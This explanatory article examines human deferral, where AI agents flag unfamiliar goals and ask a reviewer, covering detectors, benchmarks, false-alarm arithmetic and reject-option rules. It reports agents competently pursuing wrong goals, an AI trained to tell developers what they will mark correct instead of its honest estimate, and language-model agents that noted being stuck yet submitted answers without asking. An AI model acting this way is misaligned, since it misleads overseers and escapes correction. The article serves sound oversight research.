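# Human deferral as a safeguard for AI agents that flag unfamiliar goals

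## What it means for an agent to flag an unfamiliar goal and ask a person

Human deferral is a safeguard for AI agents that carry out goals people give them. When an agent meets a goal unlike those in its training, it stops, flags that the goal looks unfamiliar, and defers the decision to a person, called the reviewer. Researchers also call this asking for help, escalation or human oversight, and they study it in robots, game-playing programs and coding assistants.

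### Agents that take a goal as an input

A goal-conditioned agent receives its goal as an input, which may be a target image, a vector of numbers or a sentence, and acts to reach it. For example, a simulated robot arm may receive the instruction to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket. This task comes from LIBERO, a widely used benchmark for vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The same network, unchanged, may later receive an instruction about the butter. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) write the policy of such an agent as π(a | s, g), the probability of choosing action a in state s when the goal is g.

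When an agent's goals are places or arrangements of objects, it is often trained on recordings of a robot. The training algorithm picks a state the robot reached later in the recording and treats it as if it had been the goal from the start, so every recording supplies examples of achieved goals. A goal outside the range of these examples is unfamiliar, or "out of support" in the technical literature.

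Many agents use a network to turn the raw goal into a compact list of numbers, called the goal representation, and act on that instead. This helps because a raw goal, such as a photograph of a tidy table, can include irrelevant details like shadows and background clutter. Park and colleagues build their representation from temporal distance, the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal from each other state. In a maze, two spots on either side of a wall may be physically close but a hundred steps apart, and only the step count helps the agent get from one to the other.

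Learned estimates of how close an agent is to its goal can be wrong. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) plots the estimates a standard network learned in a large maze. The network rated spots near the goal in a straight line as nearly there, as if the walls were not there. It returns a number for every input, however strange, with nothing to mark the number as an error or a guess.

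It is unclear how much the goal representation matters. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gave maze agents exact distances in place of learned ones, then corrupted those distances until the ranking of distant goals was partly reversed. On a large maze, this lowered success by only 5 to 6 percentage points, while adding features that described the agent's own position raised one algorithm's success from 32% to 84%. The paper limits its conclusion to navigation from recorded data, but the result suggests that a detector that inspects only the goal may miss the cause of an agent's failures.

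### Unfamiliar goals, new situations and wrong goals

The salad dressing task can go wrong in three ways, and they leave very different traces.

When the goal itself is unfamiliar, a bystander watching the agent for confusion would often see none. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, and the robot arm still went through nearly the same motions, reaching for the salad dressing and trying to put it in the basket. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) found a milder effect in two newer models, which reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to altered direction words, but comparatively weakly to instructions naming objects that did not exist.

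A goal can also be familiar when the situation is new. For example, the instruction may be the same as in training, but the bottle has been moved. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models by swapping the requested object with another. Five of them closed the gripper almost exclusively at the old location, on whatever was now there. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

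When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, π0.5's attention from the object's name followed the bottle to its new position, but in most tests the arm still went to the old one. Blocking the route inside the network that runs from the instruction through the image cut successful reaches from 29 to 0 (on a stricter count than the 42). Blocking the direct route from instruction to action raised them from 29 to 64. So the network had located the bottle, but a habit tied to the wording of the instruction overrode that information. A detector that reads the network's internals might be able to use this conflict to decide when to defer, even though the arm's movement looks routine.

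The boundary between these two cases is unclear. Zhang and colleagues also left a scene unchanged but requested a different object in it, one the models knew from another task. Three models went to the location of the scene's original task, and the other three mostly went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scene. The request and the scene are both familiar and only their pairing is new, so a check that compares each separately with the training data would flag neither.

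The hardest case is an agent that has learned a wrong goal and finds nothing odd about it. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of a wrong goal that matched the intended one during training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied it in small mazes. Each of 108 agents was rewarded for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, some of them in two stages with two different objects. The agents were then tested in mazes containing two objects at once, in 276 different pairings. Although nothing in training settled which object an agent should prefer, a single score per object predicted which of the two it would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually influenced preferences more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted through a second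 stage that rewarded something else. The study did not test flagging, but an agent with such settled preferences walks purposefully to the wrong object, so there may be little hesitation for a detector to pick up.

Training may not reliably remove a wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that answers questions about the weather, whose developers can check its answers about temperature but have no measurement of sunshine. An honest version of the AI reports its own best estimate, while another version reports whatever the developers would mark as correct. As long as the developers' marks are accurate, both versions earn the same reward. The paper proves that no training strategy relying only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest version, even when the feedback is perfect. The proof doesn't rule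 out methods that usually work or methods that look inside the network. But flagging is also a trained behaviour, so the same doubt applies to an agent's report that its goal is in order.

Deferral can help only if the agent flags the goal in time. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) observed an agent in the video game CoinRun that asked for help mostly after it had run past its target. A separate component that checks targets has to generalize too. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an estimator that rejects bad targets before the agent pursues them, but acknowledges that judging a target requires understanding whether and how the agent could reach it.

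### Deferral, refusal and caution

Trinh and colleagues use "acting cautiously" to mean refusing to act and requesting assistance instead. This definition combines refusal, caution and deferral, which differ in practice. A robot arm that refuses leaves the bottle where it is and ends the job. One that is merely cautious carries on, perhaps more slowly or with a move it can undo, and still makes the decision itself. One that defers passes the decision to a reviewer, who may approve the action, change it or call it off. Engineers can evaluate a refusing or cautious agent on its own, but they have to evaluate a deferring agent together with its reviewer, because the result depends on both.

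*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) formally models the interaction between agent and person. At every step the agent either plays (acts on its own) or asks, and the person simultaneously either trusts or oversees. In three of the four combinations, the agent's proposed action goes ahead. One of those three is when the agent asks and the person trusts, so asking has no effect unless the person oversees. The model also doesn't let the person override an agent that did not ask, because it is meant for settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible. Many real deployments also have a stop button, but that is a separate safeguard because it depends on somebody noticing the problem without a flag.

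### Four links in a chain

For deferral to stop a harmful action, four things have to happen in order. The agent flags the case before it acts, an answer arrives in time, the answer is correct, and the agent obeys it. Hence:

share of harmful cases stopped = share flagged before acting × share of those answered in time × share of those answered correctly × share of those answers obeyed

If each of the four links holds in 90% of cases, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, so about a third of the harm gets through. To stop 90% overall, each link would need to hold about 97.4% of the time. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so if the agent flags half of the harmful cases, even flawless reviewers can stop only half.

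Each share counts only the cases that passed the previous step, which makes the multiplication exact. If a team measures its reviewers on easy questions and uses that figure in the calculation, the result will be too optimistic, because a working detector sends reviewers the strange cases. The shares also affect one another. A more sensitive detector raises the share flagged but sends reviewers more questions, which can lower the share they answer in time.

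The timing link applies only if the agent will eventually act without an answer, as a vehicle in moving traffic must. If an agent can stay still indefinitely without doing damage, a late reviewer reduces how much work it gets done but not its safety.

A plain "stop" that cuts the power may not depend on the agent's obedience, but a correction often does, because it reaches the agent as a new instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports a test that changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. The models still tended to go for the soup. A reviewer who typed that correction to such a robot arm would have answered correctly and in time, but without effect.

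The example fleet is an invented deployment of 200 agents. Each agent has 30 goals per eight-hour day, so the fleet has 6,000 goals a day, of which 1%, or 60, are unfamiliar. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all 60 would end in harm if the agents acted on their own judgment, that an agent goes ahead if it gets no answer, and that each link in the chain works 90% of the time.

| Stage | Cases remaining |
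|---|---|
| Unfamiliar goals in a day | 60 |
| Flagged before the agent acts | 54 |
| Answered in time | 48.6 |
| Answered correctly | 43.7 |
| Answer obeyed, harm stopped | 39.4 |

About 21 harmful actions a day go through. Without deferral it would have been 60.

### An inexpensive safeguard or a relocated failure

Supporters of asking a person start with mistakes that nobody can undo. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between two unlabelled actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. An agent can't solve this by trial and error, because a wrong first choice is permanent, but it can ask a mentor who knows the answer. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent with such a mentor can come to perform nearly as well as the mentor while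 the rate of its questions falls towards zero.

The proof assumes that the agent can judge how similar a new state is to those it has seen, which the robot arms above did badly. The result also concerns the very long run. The bound on the agent's total shortfall grows with the number of steps T as T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With n = 10, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps. This is a worst case, and real agents may learn far faster, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the reviewers of any particular fleet will get few requests in a given week.

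Some practical evidence also supports deferral. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) describes a simulated household agent that must fetch a particular object from several candidates. When trained without the option to ask questions, the agent did about as well as if it had picked a candidate at random. It did significantly better when it could ask, although a language model played the user. In Overman and Bayati's grid world, the simulated overseer knew nothing of the agent's task and picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. The pair still finished without any safety violations, which suggests that a reviewer does not always need to be clever. Coding tools already ask people for input to some extent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a usage study by the AI company Anthropic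 found that its coding agent Claude Code pauses to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it.

Critics accept most of this but question how well people will review the requests. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a trade-off in which too little intervention lets harmful actions through and too much wastes the agent's autonomy. Critics worry that too much intervention will also let harmful actions through, since, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes, the quality of review can drop when approval requests become too frequent or rushed. Overman and Bayati cite a related danger from the International AI Safety Report, "passive loss of control", in which no AI rebels but decisions become too complex or too numerous for people to oversee. The failure would then lie with the reviewer instead of the agent,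 and it may be harder to see because a person has approved every action.

Part of the disagreement comes from whether one considers a single agent in the example fleet or the people reviewing its questions. A single agent meets an unfamiliar goal about once every three working days, and asking is almost no burden to it. But the reviewers receive a question every eight minutes, even if the detector flags only the fleet's 60 unfamiliar goals. If the fleet grows to 2,000 agents and the review team stays the same size, each agent asks as rarely as before, but the reviewers receive a question every 48 seconds.

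## Choosing the signal that makes the agent ask

The figure of one question every eight minutes assumes a perfect detector. Real detectors miss some unfamiliar goals and flag some familiar ones. Most compute a score for the situation, and the agent asks when the score crosses a threshold. The designer has to decide what the score measures and where to set the threshold.

### Uncertainty about the next action

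The signals that require the least extra computation use numbers the agent already computes. An agent that chooses from a fixed menu of actions, such as the buttons of a video game, gives each action i a raw score z_i, called a logit. The softmax formula, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), turns logits into probabilities. Several signals can be calculated directly from these logits and probabilities.

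| Signal | Formula | The agent asks when the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | max p_i | low |
| Highest logit | max z_i | low |
| Margin | largest p_i minus second-largest p_i | low |
| Entropy | −Σ p_i log₂ p_i | high |

If an agent with four possible actions gives one of them a 97% probability and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. If it gives each action 25%, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four actions.

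High entropy can mean either that the agent hasn't learned what to do, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, or that several actions are equally good, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a robot arm that can pass a bottle on either side may split its probability evenly between two good routes, and asking a reviewer to choose would waste their time. Low entropy doesn't show that the agent knows what to do, because an agent can be confidently wrong.

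Many newer robot policies also have no list of actions to choose from, because they generate continuous movement from random noise. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses this kind of uncertainty to trigger requests for help, but only in models that generate movements token by token, as a language model generates text.

### Disagreement between copies of the agent

An ensemble is a set of policies trained separately on the same data. The policies tend to learn the same action in situations the data cover well, but they may choose different actions where the data are thin. The size of their disagreement is therefore a rough measure of how unfamiliar a situation is.

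An ensemble of policies targets epistemic uncertainty more directly than entropy does, but it takes a lot of computing. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) compared a two-policy ensemble with a detector that uses a single policy's internal features. Over 15 rounds of retraining, the ensemble needed about 15 GPU-hours of extra computing and the single-policy detector about 15 GPU-minutes. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a substitute for the ensemble that takes less computing. It perturbs one trained policy and measures how far the resulting actions diverge, with no further training.

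Copies of the policy can also share the same flaw. If every recording rewards the same wrong goal, all the copies may learn to pursue it and therefore agree.

### Distance from the training data

Anomaly detectors ignore the agent's choice of action and measure how far an input lies from the training examples. Deep SVDD, a common method, trains a network to squeeze the training observations into the smallest possible sphere, and the score of a new observation is its distance from the centre. Keller and colleagues use a different score:

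u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

z is the new input, Z is the set of training examples, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 for identical inputs towards 0 for distant ones. K is the matrix of similarities between training examples, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. With a single training example, the formula simplifies to 1 − k²/(1 + λ). The score is close to 0 for a copy of that example, about 0.75 for an input with similarity 0.5, and close to 1 for anything far away.

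A designer can apply such a score to the raw camera image, to the agent's internal features or to the goal alone. A designer could also train a classifier to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but the recordings contain only familiar examples. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) addresses this by generating artificial states and training the classifier to reject any that don't match a recorded one.

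All of these signals depend on a representation that keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. *Dueling World Models* (2026) reports a case where the representation misplaced the goal. In a four-room maze, every training episode ended when the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded steps started there. The network placed the goal state 10.5 cells from its true position, while its error for every other cell was about 0.005. The planner never succeeded, although all the usual measures of prediction quality looked perfect. Letting the data-collecting policy walk through the goal raised success from 0 to 100%. A distance-based detector using the original representation would have measured from the wrong position and might have judged the goal familiar.

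### The CoinRun experiment

Trinh and colleagues tested several of these signals on an agent known to learn a wrong goal. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The team used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place. The agent often jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall, because running right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training.

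A second agent, trained on the altered levels, stood in for the human reviewer. Whenever the first agent asked, the second chose its action for that step. A run earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. The team ran each experiment on 1,000 randomly generated levels. They recorded how often the agent asked and compared signals at equal ask rates, rather than deducting points for questions.

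Five signals came from the action distribution: the highest probability, the highest logit, the probability and the logit of the action the agent sampled, and the entropy. The team recorded each signal during ordinary training levels and used percentiles of the recorded values as thresholds. For example, if the threshold is the 20th percentile of the highest probability, the agent asks whenever it is less confident than it was in 80% of the recorded steps.

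In the altered levels, a threshold at the 20th percentile led to an ask rate close to 20%, and the other percentiles matched their ask rates just as closely. So the agent was about as confident overall with the coin in the wrong place as it had been in training, which suggests that the signals weren't reacting to the coin's position.

All five signals still beat the agent playing without help, even at low ask rates, and did not differ significantly from one another. But the team examined the runs and found that the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely when it reached the coin. Asking this late only loses a few points in CoinRun, but an agent that deletes files or moves money would be asking after it had already done so.

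The team then tried Deep SVDD, which should react to a coin in an unusual place. On the raw image, it barely improved on the action-based signals, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It did clearly better on the agent's internal features, but the team found no link between the agent's questions and the appearance of the coin.

Finally, they had the agent ask at random, with a fixed probability at every step. This significantly outperformed the five action-based signals and did about as well as Deep SVDD, probably because the agent gets some guidance before it makes its mistake. An agent that asks on a random 5% of steps has a 79% chance of asking at least once in its first 30 steps, whether or not it has noticed anything.

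Random asking succeeded partly because of the set-up, though. The team had moved the coin in every test level, so a random question could hardly land on a familiar one. In the example fleet, by contrast, 99 out of 100 random questions would concern familiar goals.

To see how much room for improvement there was, Trinh and colleagues trained two comparison policies directly on the altered levels, with the second agent available. No real deployment could do this, because the changes wouldn't be known in advance. At each step, the comparison policies decided only which agent's action to use. One received the raw image, and the other received the first agent's internal features (the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network). Both did far better than every other method, and better than the second agent playing alone.

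But the two policies had learned to ask in different situations. The image-based policy asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The feature-based policy asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It tended to ask near ledges. Many coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so it could do well by asking there without recognizing coins.

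This suggests that the first agent's features left out the coin, which had never mattered in its training because running right was always enough. If the features did leave it out, no detector built on them could have flagged the moved coin, whatever its formula. The evidence is indirect, because the features might hold a faint trace of the coin that the policy didn't learn to use. But training would have rewarded the feature-based policy for using such a trace, and a designer would be wise to give the detector the raw observation as well.

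### Testing signals without the expert

CoinRun is one game, so the same group built YRC-Bench, which covers 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five simulated robot tasks. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare 23 methods and evaluates more than 2,600 policies. Each question reduces the agent's reward by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step, and the final score combines results for several values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, an agent that hands every step to the expert earns almost no reward.

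Before deployment, a designer must choose a threshold without seeing the new tasks or the expert. YRC-Bench simulates both by training a weakened copy of the agent on only a few of the training tasks. The copy struggles on the rest, much as the real agent will struggle on new tasks. The real agent has mastered the training tasks, so it serves as the expert. YRC-Bench then tests each threshold on this pair and keeps the one that works best.

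The rehearsal is realistic only if the weakened copy is about as bad at the training tasks as the real agent will be at the new ones. A designer therefore needs a rough idea of how the agent will perform after deployment. The team left out environments where they couldn't produce a good match, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would in general. In the remaining 19, replacing the rehearsal with the true test conditions barely improved results, except in CoinRun and one other game.

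No method performed best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. The simple probability-based signals significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in the CoinRun study. Swapping in policies trained on the test environments produced the largest gains, helping substantially in ten of the 19. The team concludes that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule for deciding when to ask.

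A designer therefore can't pick the best signal from a published ranking. The designer probably needs to compare several in the actual deployment, including random asking, because a signal that does no better than random asking isn't worth using.

### Detectors for unfamiliar instructions

The CoinRun agent never receives a goal as an input. Two papers from 2026 test detectors on robot arms that do receive one, using LIBERO and its altered version LIBERO-PRO.

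*Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) fits a statistical model to a robot's features for the camera image and the instruction. Before the arm moves, a small classifier uses the distance between the current features and that model to choose between acting, abstaining, and "thinking", which means adding a description of the scene to the instruction and scoring it again. Abstaining here means refusing, but the same signal could trigger a question to a reviewer.

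The LIBERO-PRO episodes that change the task itself come closest to an unfamiliar goal. With SmolVLA, a small robot model, the detector halted 117 of these 120 episodes, and 112 of those 117 would have failed. With the larger model π0, it halted 96 of 120, and 91 of those 96 would have failed. These results are good, and much better than the CoinRun study would suggest, but the detector had an advantage because the team trained it on examples of both success and failure.

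When Izzo and colleagues tried to predict whether a robot would fail, the instruction alone was a poor guide. On a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, a detector that read only the text scored 55%, one that read only the image 84%, and one that read both 86%. Keller and colleagues instead tested whether detectors could recognize new inputs, and the ranking was reversed. Their instruction-only detector perfectly separated strongly reworded instructions from the originals, while their camera-only detectors did no better than chance. A reworded instruction is new, but the goal behind it is the same, so a flag would often be a false alarm.

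Keller and colleagues also built detectors that use the network's features after it has combined the image and instruction. These can detect when a familiar request is paired with a familiar scene for the first time, which separate checks of the image and instruction miss.

Their main experiment used a SmolVLA policy trained at first on only three of ten target tasks, with random demonstrations added later. Across tasks, the correlation between a detector's score and the failure rate was 0.77 for their best single-policy detector, 0.75 for the best ensemble score, and only 0.43 for the entropy of the planned movements. Counting the training demonstrations the policy had seen of each task gave 0.82. Someone has to identify which task a new request belongs to before using this count, so it can't replace a detector in the field. But the result suggests that much of what these detectors pick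 up is how well the training data covers each task.

The detectors were much weaker within a single task than across tasks. The team used each detector to choose the most uncertain starting positions, handed those to a stronger policy, and scored the choices on a scale where 0 equals choosing at random and 1 equals choosing with hindsight. The best detector scored 0.51 over all tasks together but only 0.11 within tasks. Some of the weakness within tasks is unavoidable, because after ten rounds of added demonstrations, 44% of the variation in outcomes came from chance differences between repeated runs of the same situation. An operator should expect such a detector to recognize an unfamiliar task much more reliably than a difficult instance of a known one.

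Other detectors look for signs of failure once the robot arm is moving. *SAFE* (2025) reports that when a run goes wrong, the robot's internal features drift into the same "failure zone" whatever the task. A detector trained on some tasks can therefore work on others. *SAFE* sets the detector's threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method for controlling error rates. Waiting for signs of failure gives the detector more evidence but leaves the reviewer less time to respond.

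Agents don't always fail at unfamiliar goals. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) describes a robot policy that extrapolates to goals outside its training and indicates which new goals its extrapolation is better supported for. An agent like this could skip some of the questions it would ask if it relied on novelty alone, though so far the method handles only compact goal representations, without images or language.

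### Agents that learn when to ask

An agent can also learn when to ask, with asking as one of its available actions. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot chooses at every step between exploring on its own and requesting help. Its policy, learned from recorded data, accounts for the operator's expertise and whether help is likely to speed up the task.

Language-model agents can ask questions in plain words, but they often don't. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential pieces of information removed or made unclear. In one task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". The agent has a tool for asking a person, played by a language model that gives the missing fact only in reply to a question that targets it. The table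 gives the share of tasks the agent solved within three attempts and the share of gaps it asked about.

| Model | Database tasks: all facts given | Had to ask | Gaps asked about | Programming tasks: all facts given | Had to ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
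| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The number of solved tasks drops so steeply partly because an agent fails a task if it misses even one gap. The share of gaps an agent asks about is a better measure of whether it asks when it should, and no model reached 40% on programming tasks.

The GPT models mostly acted confidently on a wrong belief, so they hardly used the tool. Claude often noticed that something was wrong. In 45% of the failures the team classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Better detection would not fix this second problem, because the agent had the signal and didn't act on it.

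The gaps also tended to appear only after work had begun. When Claude received the database task without access to the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, down from 61%. Izzo and colleagues' robot detector runs once, before the arm moves, so a similar check would come too early for most of these gaps.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for a question that targeted a real gap, lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. On tasks it hadn't trained on, it asked about more of the gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it seems to have learned something general.

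The size of the rewards determines how readily such an agent asks. If a question has probability p of identifying a real gap, its immediate expected reward is 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p), which is positive whenever p exceeds 25%. The final reward lowers that threshold further, so the agent gains by asking even when roughly three out of four of its questions identify no real gap. This suits a benchmark where every task has gaps, but it could overwhelm the people reviewing a fleet of agents whose tasks rarely have them.

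In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) trained a Minecraft agent in how to question a human expert, but used a fixed rule for when to ask. The agent asks after more than three failed attempts. They report that success rates rose by 32% on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70% on very difficult ones. The rule takes few resources, is easy to understand, and works when failure does no damage. It would do little against goal misgeneralization, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may never register a failed attempt.

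An agent that lacks information has options besides asking. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent must choose a supplier without knowing the latest acceptable delivery time. It can ask, search the documents, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the missing fact.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software vendor Cosmic, on the most complex tasks the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%.

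Few of these stops resemble a flag for an unfamiliar goal. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% were to get approval before acting. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Usage data can show how often an agent asks, but they provide little evidence of how often it fails to ask when it should. HiL-Bench measures those failures directly, and its results are much less reassuring.

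### How many of the flags are real

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar goals are rare. Of the example fleet's 6,000 daily goals, 60 are unfamiliar and 5,940 familiar. Suppose the detector catches 80% of the unfamiliar goals and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones:

- real flags: 0.80 × 60 = 48
- false alarms: 0.05 × 5,940 = 297
- total: 345 flags a day, of which 48, or 14%, are real

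The reviewers now receive a question every 83 seconds instead of every eight minutes, and six out of seven questions are about nothing unusual. Another 12 unfamiliar goals never reach the reviewers.

In general, a share b of goals is unfamiliar, and the detector flags a share t of the unfamiliar goals and a share f of the familiar ones. The share of flags that are correct is then bt / (bt + (1 − b)f). When b is small, f matters far more than t. The table applies the formula to other detectors, including the one by Izzo and colleagues at the rates they measured with π0. Those rates are for predicting failures, so they allow only a rough comparison when applied to unfamiliar goals.

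| Detector | Real flags per day | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 48 | 297 | 14% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 60 | 297 | 17% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 48 | 59 | 45% |
| Izzo and colleagues on LIBERO-PRO (95.4%, 8.2%) | 57 | 487 | 11% |
| Izzo and colleagues on LIBERO (79.7%, 12.4%) | 48 | 737 | 6% |
| Random questions about 345 goals | 3 | 342 | 1% |

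Raising the detector's catch rate to 100% barely changes the share of flags that are real, while cutting the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 1% triples it. The random row also shows why the CoinRun result doesn't carry over to a fleet like this one. With the same number of questions, the detector in the first row finds about 14 times as many unfamiliar goals as asking at random would.

Repeated checks make false alarms more common. HiL-Bench suggests that an agent should keep checking as it works. But if each check wrongly flags 5% of familiar goals and the errors are independent, ten checks would flag about 40% of them, producing about 2,400 false alarms a day. The true figure would be lower because successive checks tend to give the same result, but a threshold that looks strict for a single check may be far too loose for a whole task.

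Establishing a low rate of false alarms takes a lot of testing. On a physical robot, Izzo and colleagues' detector let all 30 familiar runs go ahead. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10%, which would mean more than 500 false alarms a day in the example fleet. To show that the rate is below 1%, a team would need about 300 familiar runs in a row without a false alarm.

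## Deciding whether a person would do better

A flag suggests that the agent may fail, but reviewers make mistakes too, and each question takes up their time. The agent should therefore ask only when the reviewer's decision is likely to be better than its own by enough to justify that time.

### Chow's rule and the cost of asking

The usual starting point is a rule for machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, looked for the best way to handle characters distorted by worn print or noise in the device. The machine could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow assigned losses to the consequences of the machine's decisions and minimized the expected total. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the resulting rule: the machine should reject a case when its expected loss from answering exceeds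 the loss from rejecting.

To apply the rule to an agent, let C be the loss from an error, e_A the probability that the agent errs on this case, and q the loss from asking a question. Acting alone has an expected loss of C × e_A, so the agent asks when C × e_A > q. If C is 100 and q is 2, the agent asks whenever its chance of error exceeds 2%.

This version charges a fixed amount for every question, as if the reviewer were always right. If the reviewer errs with probability e_P, asking has an expected cost of C × e_P + q, and the agent should ask when

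C × e_A > C × e_P + q, or equivalently e_A − e_P > q / C

With the same costs, the reviewer's error rate must be more than 2 percentage points below the agent's. The table shows this calculation for an agent that errs 5% of the time.

| Reviewer's error rate | Expected loss if the agent acts | Expected loss if it asks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Ask |
| 3% | 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | No difference |
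| 4% | 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Act |

The fixed threshold of 2% would have the agent ask in all three cases.

Error rates alone can mislead if some mistakes do more damage than others. Suppose the reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, but only by refusing harmless actions, and each needless refusal causes a loss of 5. The expected loss from asking is then 0.20 × 5 + 2 = 3. The agent's expected loss is 5, so the reviewer is worth asking despite erring four times as often as the agent. The lava-avoiding overseer in Overman and Bayati's grid world was useful for a similar reason.

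The rule also determines how many false alarms are acceptable. In the example fleet, 14% of the first detector's flags were real. If the agents would fail at every unfamiliar goal and at no familiar one, acting on a flagged goal has an expected loss of about 14. Asking reduces the expected loss as long as the reviewers err on fewer than about 12% of the flags. If only 6% of flags are real, the limit is about 4%. Asking about randomly chosen goals never reduces the expected loss with these values, because a random goal has a 1% chance of being unfamiliar, so acting on it has an expected loss of 1, while asking adds 2.

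All of this depends on knowing the error rates. An agent that estimates its chance of error at 1% when it is really 50% will go ahead, accepting an expected loss of 50 to avoid the loss of 2 from asking a question. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. A designer could do something similar for an agent by setting a lower error threshold for deleting files than for reading them.

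Chow also considered a version with no penalty per question, which fixes the share of cases the machine may reject and minimizes errors among the rest. This is closer to giving an agent a query budget. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate.

### Training a system to compare itself with a person

Learning to defer builds the comparison between person and model into training. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that a system trained only to reject uncertain cases ignores how well the person will handle them. They trained a model and its deferral rule together, counting the person's errors as part of the loss. At every deferral rate, the resulting system was more accurate than one trained only to reject. The best versions also outperformed the person alone and the model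 alone.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the joint loss as

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

x is the case, y the right answer, h(x) the model's answer and m the person's. r(x) is 0 when the model decides and 1 when it defers, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The system therefore pays for the model's errors only on cases the model keeps, and for the person's errors only on cases it hands over.

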